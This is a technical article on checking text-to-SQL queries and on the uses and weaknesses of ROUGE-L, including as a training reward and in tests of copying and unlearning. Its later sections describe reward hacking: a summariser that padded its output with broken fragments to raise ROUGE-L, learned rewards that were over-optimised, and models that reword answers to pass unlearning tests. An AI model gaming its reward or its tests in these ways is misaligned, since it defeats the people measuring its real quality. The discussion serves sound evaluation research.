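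Execution accuracy also rejects some correct queries. *FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example question *Who has the highest score?* The gold query returns one student's first and last name. A query that puts the last name first fails, and so does one that returns both students when two tie for the top score, although returning both is arguably the better answer.

Kim and colleagues measured how often this happens on 200 query pairs from BIRD, half with matching results and half without. Three SQL experts judged whether each generated query answered the question. They rejected 21 of the 100 queries whose results matched and accepted 17 of the 100 whose results differed. Execution accuracy is therefore much better evidence than an overlap score, but it still misjudged about one query in five.

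### Test suites of many databases

A test suite runs the generated query and the reference query on several databases with the same schema but different data. The generated query passes only if its results match the reference query's on all of them. The hard part is choosing databases with rows that make an incorrect query return a different result.

Zhong and colleagues built their 2020 suites in three steps:

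1. Change the gold query in one place at a time to make "neighbour" queries, for example by replacing `>` with `>=`, changing 34 to 33 or dropping a condition. Most neighbours are wrong answers to the question.
2. Fill databases with random values that fit the schema, and mix in the gold query's own constants and close variants of them, so that borderline cases occur.
3. Keep a database only if it separates the gold query from a neighbour that no database kept so far has separated from it.

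The gold queries in Spider's development set had 94 neighbours each on average. A single database failed to distinguish 5% of these neighbours from their gold queries, while 1,000 random databases distinguished more than 99%. Many of the remaining neighbours were equivalent to the gold query, such as one with `COUNT(*) != 1` in place of `COUNT(*) > 1` for groups that always have at least one row. Generating the databases took about a week on 16 processors, but this happens only once, and later evaluations use just the small set that was kept.

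The researchers then read 100 generated queries on which the suites and exact set match disagreed, and the suites were right every time. That sample gives little evidence about wrong queries that both methods accept. Because the random data is built around the gold query's constants, a suite can miss a condition that the model invented. If the gold query asks for everyone over 30 and the generated one adds `city != 'Oslo'`, the results will match unless the random data includes someone over 30 who lives in Oslo. Ascoli and colleagues also object that slow queries on large databases make suites impractical.

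### Searching for a difference, or proving there is none

A verifier uses logic instead of guessed data to look for a database on which two queries return different results. It gives each table a few rows with unknown values, writes both queries as logical constraints on those values and adds the constraint that the results differ. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. For `age > 30` and `age >= 30`, it returns a table with one person aged 30, whom only the second query selects.

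Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bound to be Complete*, make the constraints simpler by describing a query as a function that counts how often each row appears in the result. One of their queries lists hotels with fewer than four stars and then, with `UNION ALL`, adds hotels that cost less than 500. The other lists only the hotels with fewer than four stars. For a row t, the counts are:

f₁(t) = hotel(t) × [star < 4] + hotel(t) × [price < 500]

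f₂(t) = hotel(t) × [star < 4]

Here hotel(t) is the number of copies of the row in the table, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The functions differ by hotel(t) × [price < 500], so any hotel priced under 500 is a counterexample. The researchers' tool handled all 997 query pairs they derived from Spider, while an earlier tool supported 716.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of search to published text-to-SQL results, using the queries that ten systems wrote for 1,533 BIRD questions. For each query that had passed the official execution test, the researchers searched for a database with at most five rows per table on which it and the gold query returned different results. Finding one took under four seconds on average. The researchers also ran both queries on each database they found to confirm that the results differed.

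Accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points for every system. CSC-32B dropped from 71.3% to 57.8% and from first place to fourth. The researchers read a random sample of 50 of CSC-32B's separated queries and blamed the generated query in 26% of them, an ambiguous question in 10%, and the gold query in the remaining 64%. If that sample is typical, only about 3.5 of the 13.5 lost points came from the model's own errors.

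Failing to find a table on which two queries give different results does not prove that they are equivalent. For example, a query that lists cities with more than five employees and one that lists cities with more than six both return nothing on any table of five rows, so a search limited to five rows finds no difference. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) warns that evaluators trust such results. In practice, searches with small row limits find most differences, and Klopfenstein and colleagues found few more beyond three rows. Their tool also leaves queries it can't handle marked as passes. It supported about 95% of the relevant BIRD pairs but only 51% to 61% on Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark.

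The opposite error is a counterexample that could never occur, such as a patient who leaves hospital before arriving. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) describes SpotIt+, a later version that lets users rule out such data with their own constraints.

Provers try to show that two queries are equivalent on databases of every size, but each prover covers only part of SQL. *SeQLean* (2026) turns a pair of queries into a theorem for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The theorem includes assumptions such as unique ids, so a reader can see what the proof depends on. A proof is enough to accept the generated query, but a failed attempt leaves the question open because the queries may be equivalent even if the prover can't show it.

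### LLM graders that read the question

All the checks so far compare the generated query with the gold one. An LLM grader can also check whether the query answers the question. FLEX gives the model the question, the schema, any background knowledge, both queries, both results and detailed criteria. On the 200 BIRD pairs, it agreed with the experts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, against 0.62 for execution accuracy. The extra information seems to matter, because an earlier GPT-4o grader that received only the two queries and the schema reached 0.52, below execution accuracy.

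*ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) went further and hid the gold query from the first grader. If the generated and gold queries return different results, a "Prover" judges the generated query from the question and the database alone. If the Prover approves it, a "Refuter" sees the gold query and uses it to argue against that approval. If the results match, only the Refuter runs, and it looks for accidental matches like those in the employee table. The Refuter can also report that the gold query is wrong or the question ambiguous.

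ROSE was tested on 585 generated queries from Spider and BIRD that experts had labelled. The counts below reproduce the paper's summary statistics. All the LLM graders in the table use OpenAI's o3.

| Check | Correct queries accepted (of 426) | Wrong queries accepted (of 159) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 4 | 0 | 0.01 |
| ETM | 49 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Execution accuracy | 171 | 3 | 0.26 |
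| FLEX | 307 | 4 | 0.57 |
| ROSE, Prover only | 400 | 59 | 0.61 |
| ROSE | 387 | 9 | 0.80 |

The Prover alone accepts too many wrong queries. Adding the Refuter removed 50 of its 59 wrong acceptances and lost only 13 correct queries, so the gold query is useful evidence even when it isn't the standard for correctness.

The test set makes execution accuracy look worse than usual. Execution accuracy accepted only 30% of these queries, while the BIRD systems that produced many of them score between 51% and 72% on a standard part of BIRD, so the set probably contains an unusually large share of queries whose results don't match the reference. Pei and colleagues also dropped every query on which their two experts disagreed, which removes the hardest cases and raises every grader's score. FLEX's kappa was 0.87 in its own paper and 0.57 here, and each grader came out best in the paper that introduced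 it. Replacing o3 with DeepSeek-R1 lowered ROSE's kappa to 0.64 and FLEX's to 0.29.

The choice of check can reverse a comparison between systems. On 500 BIRD questions, GPT-5 without special training scored 55.7% on execution accuracy, while CSC-SQL, a system trained for the task, scored 71.5%. By ROSE, GPT-5 scored 88.9% and CSC-SQL 78.3%. Pei and colleagues attribute the reversal to training that teaches a model the benchmark's conventions. o3 may also be biased towards another OpenAI model, although ROSE also raised the scores of models from other developers.

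*AgentNLQ* (2026) reports that people agreed with its LLM judge on 231 of 235 BIRD queries, but they were reviewing the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them, and the judge saw only the first 500 characters of each result. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes that LLM graders of SQL, like those of prose, can give different verdicts on the same query from one call to the next.

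### When the gold query is wrong

The gold queries may be the largest problem for all these checks. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited BIRD Mini-Dev, a 500-question subset of BIRD, and Spider 2.0-Snow, a set of long queries for the Snowflake database service. An AI agent ran test queries to flag suspicious examples, and people then checked each flag and looked for similar errors elsewhere. They found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD Mini-Dev examples (52.8%) and 76 of 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples (62.8%).

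One BIRD question is about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the gold query uses a column that includes kindergarten. A Spider 2.0-Snow query swaps longitude and latitude, so it searches the wrong part of the world. More than half of the faulty examples in each benchmark involved a misunderstanding of the data or the schema, such as a join that counts the same row several times.

Other audits give lower figures. Pei and colleagues cite one that found faulty gold queries for 6.9% of BIRD's development questions, while at least one annotator flagged about 25% of their own sample. Jin and Zhu's figure is higher partly because they also count ambiguous questions and unclear output formats. Excluding every example with such an ambiguity still leaves 185 of the 498 BIRD examples (37%) with another kind of error.

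To see the effect on rankings, Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of 100 BIRD questions and tested 16 systems on the full set before and after. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.32, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 16 systems. The exact new ranking is uncertain with only 100 questions, but changes this large are hard to dismiss.

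When a gold query is wrong, correct queries fail and queries that repeat the annotator's mistake pass. In several BIRD examples, the annotator wrote `COUNT` without the `DISTINCT` needed to count each item once. CHESS included `DISTINCT` and lost credit, while another system made the annotator's mistake and got credit until the gold queries were corrected.

ROUGE-L also rewards agreement with a faulty gold query. If the gold query is `SELECT COUNT(id) FROM visits WHERE year = 2023`, a copy of it scores 1.0, while the correct query with `DISTINCT` scores 0.94. Test suites and provers don't fix this, because they only check more exactly whether two queries agree. Zhong and colleagues found a Spider gold query that asks for populations `BETWEEN 160000 AND 90000`, with the larger number first. It returns nothing on any database, so a suite would accept any other query that always returns nothing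 and reject the correct one.

The easiest way to find errors in gold queries is to look where good systems' queries give different results from them. On 36 BIRD questions, all ten systems passed the official test but failed the search by Klopfenstein and colleagues. The gold query was wrong in 31 of these, and the question was ambiguous in three. ROSE's Refuter can also flag possible errors. With o3, about 84% of the gold queries it flagged were wrong.

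### Which check to use

The right combination depends on what is available. With a populated database:

1. Run both queries on a read-only copy with a time limit. Count duplicates, and compare row order when the question asks for one.
2. If the results match, test the pair on a suite of databases or with a bounded verifier. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) runs its verifier only at this point, with two rows per table and a 30-second limit. Keep every counterexample database, because it may catch errors in other systems' queries.
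3. If the results differ, give the question, schema, queries and results to an LLM grader, and ask separately whether each query answers the question.
4. Have someone who knows SQL read a sample from each group, and every question on which most systems disagree with the gold query. Correct the faulty gold queries and score all the systems again.

Several ways of checking SQL queries work with a schema and no data. Preparing each query against empty tables catches syntax errors and nonexistent column names. A test suite can then fill those tables with random rows, and a bounded verifier doesn't need real data either. ETM can accept some equivalent queries without running them. An LLM grader can judge the rest from the question and the schema, but people should check more of its verdicts because it has no real results to use. FuncEvalGMN is another option if the team has labelled pairs to train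 it on.

Without the data or the schema, a parser can still reject invalid SQL, and exact match can accept queries identical to the gold ones if the comparison keeps symbols and constants. The gold queries often contain enough table and column names to rebuild part of the schema, which makes some of the stronger checks possible again. Otherwise, a person or an LLM has to check the remaining queries against their questions, and the resulting accuracy is an estimate.

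Structural scores can supplement that reading. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) recommends two for organisations whose privacy rules forbid running queries. SQAM compares the queries clause by clause, giving more weight to important clauses, and TSED counts the edits needed to turn one query's syntax tree into the other's. Both follow SQL's structure better than ROUGE-L does, but a query about Rome is still only one edit away from a query about Paris. They too are therefore better for comparing versions of a system than for approving a single query.

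## Using ROUGE-L as a training reward or to detect copying

ROUGE-L can rank finished outputs fairly well but stop being a good measure of quality once someone trains a model to raise it. During training, the model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to write those that score well, whether the points come from better content or from a weakness in the metric. This changes the kind of text it writes, so any agreement between ROUGE-L and readers on previously rated text may no longer hold.

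The F1 formula, 2L/(m + n) for L matched words in texts of m and n words, has one such weakness. Suppose a model has finished a summary and could add one more word, which has probability p of extending the match. The expected score would become 2(L + p)/(m + n + 1), which is higher whenever p is greater than L/(m + n), or half the current F1. If the F1 is 0.4, adding any word with more than a 20% chance of extending the match raises the expected score, even if the word makes no sense there.

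### Training a summariser on ROUGE-L

The standard early experiment is in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), where Paulus, Xiong and Socher of Salesforce trained a model on CNN and Daily Mail articles. They first trained it in the usual way, to predict each next word of the reference summary. That method can't optimize ROUGE-L directly because it needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and ROUGE-L jumps when a word changes.

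They therefore used reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished output. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling words according to their probabilities and another by always taking the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary's words more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less probable if it had the lower one, in proportion to the difference.

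Crowdworkers then rated summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary:

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction only | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training with ROUGE-L as the reward raised the ROUGE-L score by 3.6 points but made the summaries much harder to read. Relevance also fell, even though it is close to content coverage, which ROUGE was built to measure.

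The most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences near the end. One summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button ends with "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.00, against 41.58 for the summary from a model trained on word prediction alone. The formula would lead one to expect this, since each fragment adds a few words that may match. A ROUGE-2 reward led to a similar problem, with summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

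Paulus and colleagues repaired the damage by training on both objectives at once:

combined loss = γ × (ROUGE-L loss) + (1 − γ) × (word-prediction loss)

They set γ to 0.9984, which mainly compensates for the different sizes of the two losses, so word prediction still has a real influence. It penalizes improbable strings of words, so the model can't gain much by adding fragments. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the combined model kept 1.4 of the 3.6 ROUGE-L points gained with the reward alone. On New York Times articles it kept nearly all of the gain, scoring 43.10 compared with 43.27 for the reward alone and 40.41 for word prediction alone, but nobody rated those summaries.

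The ratings didn't cover factual accuracy, so the repair is well supported only for readability and relevance. The combined model's summary of the Button article includes the false statement "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

### Optimising for ROUGE or for human preference

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with a reward learned from human preferences. The researchers, at OpenAI, collected about 65,000 human choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post and used them to train a reward model, which predicts which summary people will prefer.

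To compare ROUGE and the reward models as targets, they drew N summaries of a post from one model, kept the one with the highest score and asked human raters whether it was better than the human-written summary. Raising N, in steps up to 2,048, optimises harder for the score without further training. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models, and fell faster with too much optimisation. The paper refers here only to "ROUGE", so the result applies to the family of metrics more than to ROUGE-L in particular.

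ROUGE also predicted human preferences less accurately as the summaries improved. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from models trained only to imitate references, ROUGE matched people's preferences on about 57% of pairs. For pairs from a model trained on human preferences, it matched on 50%, the same as guessing. On those pairs, choosing the longer summary matched people's preferences 56% of the time, and the best reward model did so 62% of the time.

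The learned reward had the same weakness at a later stage. When the researchers optimised too heavily against an early version, the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward's scores rose as human preference fell. To limit this, they penalised the summarisation model for moving far from its starting point, which serves much the same purpose as the word-prediction loss in the Salesforce experiment.

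### Where developers still train on overlap

Both experiments used models that are small and old by 2026 standards, and chatbots are now normally trained on human preferences. Overlap rewards are still used in narrower settings. For example, *LexLattice* (2026) trains a summariser on the average of three ROUGE F1 scores, including summary-level ROUGE-L. This summariser can only choose paragraphs from the source document, up to a fixed number of words, and keeps them in their original order. It can still choose the wrong paragraphs, but it can't add stray words or write at length to raise its score, which rules out most of the tricks that ruined the Salesforce summaries.

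Commercial training services have also offered ROUGE-L as a reward. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a service in which the customer supplies a grader that scores every response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. ROUGE-L is one of 11 measures OpenAI lists for its text-similarity grader. The service is now closed to new users, and existing users can start training jobs only for the coming months. Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* and Seekr's *Reinforcement tuning* guides also describe text-similarity graders. Microsoft recommends text comparison when an output must be a definite label or resemble a known answer.

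Using ROUGE-L as the only grader repeats the 2017 experiment without the word-prediction loss. OpenAI lets customers combine graders, so the reward can include ROUGE-L alongside an exact check or an LLM judge. Someone should still read samples during training, because a higher average score doesn't show why it rose.

### Overlap rewards for SQL

Text-to-SQL developers have a better reason to try overlap rewards, because the natural reward, execution accuracy, gives a model little guidance when most of its queries fail. *Progress-SQL* (2026) describes two kinds of partial credit that researchers have tried. One counts the matching columns and cells in the results of the generated and reference queries, and the other compares the text of those queries.

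The text comparisons are closely related to ROUGE-L. *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the longest unbroken match between the two queries and divides the number of matching characters by the total in both. The overlap reward in *Reasoning-SQL* (Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues, 2025) is the number of different bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) found in both queries divided by the number found in either. *Reasoning-Table* (2025) gives the same formula but switches to single words for very short queries.

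The overlap reward has the same weakness as ROUGE-L. With Google's default tokeniser, the wrong query, about Rome, shares 13 of 15 bigrams with the gold query for employees in Paris and gets 0.87. The correct query that joins the two tables shares 4 of 28 and gets 0.14.

Pourreza and colleagues avoid the worst effects by giving overlap a small weight. Matching results count for 3, an LLM judge's score for 2, and each of the other rewards, including overlap, for 1. Counting only results and overlap, the correct join would get 3.14 and the query about Rome 0.87. The overlap reward mainly separates queries that get the same reward for their results. Among wrong queries it favours those that look like the gold one, and among correct queries it favours those written in the annotator's style.

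They also measured what each reward adds. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on BIRD's development questions:

| Rewards used in training | Bigram similarity | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matching results | 57.62 | 62.32% |
| + valid syntax | 58.34 | 62.84% |
| + right tables and columns | 58.34 | 63.10% |
| + bigram overlap | 62.26 | 63.75% |
| LLM judge only | 58.10 | 63.75% |
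| All rewards | 61.18 | 64.01% |

The overlap reward raised overlap by 3.9 points and accuracy by 0.65 points, or ten questions out of 1,534. The table has no margins of error, and a difference of ten questions could easily be chance. Training with the LLM judge alone reached the same accuracy, though bigram similarity was four points lower. On this evidence, a lightly weighted overlap reward does no visible harm but mostly teaches the model to write like the annotators.

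In *Reward Blindness*, Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation based on a reward's sensitivity to a type of error, which they define as the gap between its average for queries that contain the error and its average for queries that don't. If the gap is zero, training has no systematic tendency to remove the error. A wrong join condition usually changes only a few words, so an overlap reward gives queries with right and wrong joins similar scores. They estimate the sensitivity to join errors at 0.31 for a reward based only on matching results and 0.34 for the mixture that Pourreza and colleagues use. These estimates are rough because they come from error counts for four systems, none of which had been trained with these rewards.

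Other teams have dropped text comparison. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (2025) rewards query results and leaves out text overlap. Nair and colleagues report that its developers avoided additional rewards because those rewards made training unstable. Partial credit can also backfire when it isn't based on wording. In *ACE-SQL* (2026), one model picks the columns that a query needs. Rewarding the model only for exactly the right set improved its selection by 2.7 points. Partial credit improved selection by only 0.8 points and lowered the full system's accuracy by 1.5 points, perhaps because the model learned to choose reasonable but incomplete sets. *Think2SQL*, however, found that partial credit based on running the query did significantly better than right-or-wrong rewards. The two papers reward different steps, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

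The most accurate recent system also made its reward stricter instead of adding an overlap reward. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* describes a pilot run in which 32.8% of the rewards for matching results went to queries that weren't equivalent to the gold query. The developers then ran a verifier during training and subtracted 0.2 from the reward whenever it found a database on which the two queries returned different results. They also subtracted 0.1 when the model skipped a required check against the definitions supplied with the question. On a corrected set of BIRD questions, the model reached 88.55% with corrected training data alone and 91.37% with both penalties.

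### Removing near-duplicate instructions

ROUGE-L is a better choice for measuring shared wording. One common use is in making training data. *Self-Instruct* (2022) had a language model write new task instructions, filtered them and trained the model on what was left. Language models tend to repeat themselves, so the filter discards any new instruction that has a ROUGE-L score above 0.7 with an existing one. Two ten-word instructions therefore count as duplicates if at least eight words match in order.

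The filter removes repeated templates and misses repeated ideas:

| New instruction, compared with *Write a poem about the sea* | ROUGE-L F1 | Result at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about the moon | 0.83 | Discarded |
| Compose verses describing the ocean | 0.18 | Kept |

Neither mistake is serious. Wrongly discarding an instruction wastes a little computing time, and missing a repeat makes the data slightly less varied. Nobody uses the score to judge whether an instruction is good, so its weaknesses as a measure of quality don't affect the training example.

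The cut-off of 0.7 is more a convention than a finding. *SeRL* (2025) still used it, citing earlier work, alongside separate filters for unsuitable keywords, length and difficulty. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) reports that 0.7 removes about half of the generated instructions. It raised the cut-off to 0.85, which removes about 20% and would keep the poem about the moon. It also controlled variety by mixing different groups of instructions in each training batch.

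### Testing for copied text

Verbatim memorisation, where a model can reproduce the wording of a passage, matters for copyright and privacy. A test for it gives the model the start of a passage from its training data and compares the model's continuation with the real one. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a software toolkit, does this for book passages, using ROUGE-L F1 on continuations of up to 128 tokens. A paraphrase rightly scores low, because the test is for reproduced wording.

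A ROUGE-L score used to detect copying needs a baseline, because any two English passages share some common words in the same order. A fair baseline is the score of a similar model that never saw the text. ROUGE-L also allows gaps between matching words, so 40 words copied in a row can score the same as 40 matching words scattered through the output in the same order. Only the first is clear evidence of copying, and reporting the longest unbroken match alongside the score distinguishes the two cases.

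Stiennon and colleagues used a similar measure to show how much a summary copies from its source. They divided the length of the longest common subsequence of bigrams between the summary and the original text by the number of bigrams in the summary. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the result was 36.8% for the human-written references and 68.8% for T5, a model trained to imitate them.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten a fact

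Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer knows particular things, such as a person's private details, but keeps its other abilities. Researchers often test it on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, by training a model on the answers and then trying to make it forget some of them. *SoK* (2025), a survey, lists ROUGE recall as a general metric for both forgetting and retention. A low score on the facts to forget is supposed to mean that the unlearning worked, and a high score on the other facts is supposed to mean that the model is undamaged.

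But forgetting concerns the fact, and ROUGE-L measures the wording. Suppose a question asks what an invented author's father did, and the reference is *Her father worked as a florist in Lisbon*:

| Model's answer after unlearning | Does it reveal the job? | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|
| He sold flowers for a living in the Portuguese capital | Yes | 0.25 |
| Her father worked as a baker in Lisbon | No | 0.88 |
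| of of of of of of | No | 0 |

Under ROUGE-L, the answer that leaks the fact counts as a success and the wrong answer counts as a failure. The gibberish gets the best possible score, even though it may come from a broken model.

A low score for a reworded answer is especially likely in unlearning, because many methods train the model to make the reference answer less probable, which penalizes its exact words. The model can learn to reword the answer while keeping the fact, much as the Salesforce model raised its score without writing better summaries.

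Several papers describe these errors in real tests. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) gives TOFU examples of wrong answers that score high because they follow the sentence pattern of the reference. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) finds scores that are too high and scores that are too low on questions about real people, including one answer that reaches a recall of 0.5 through unimportant words alone. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) names paraphrased leaks and unnatural text as the two common cases in which ROUGE-L and similar scores misjudge unlearning.

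ROUGE-L remains in use, sometimes with additions. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports recall against both the original answer and a paraphrase of it. It also starts the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:" so that refusals aren't mistaken for forgetting. The paraphrase helps only if the model uses similar words. For example, *He sold flowers* would still score low against *Her father owned a flower shop*.

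The main replacement for ROUGE-L is an LLM judge that is given the question and the fact. *Unlearning That Lasts* asks Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a response contains all the information requested, and warns it that some responses are gibberish. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* scores 200 responses on two scales, one for natural language and one for distance in meaning from the forgotten answer. A response counts as successful forgetting only if it does well on both scales.

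A judge can still grade only the answers that the questions elicit. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) therefore rewords each question several ways, adds prompts that prime the model with related material, and keeps the worst result for each fact. A low worst-case score is much better evidence of forgetting than one low ROUGE-L score, though a stronger attack might still recover the fact.

The facts the model should keep need the same treatment. *Revisiting the Past* shows correct answers about these facts that score low on ROUGE-L because the model reworded them, which makes a harmless change of style look like lost knowledge.
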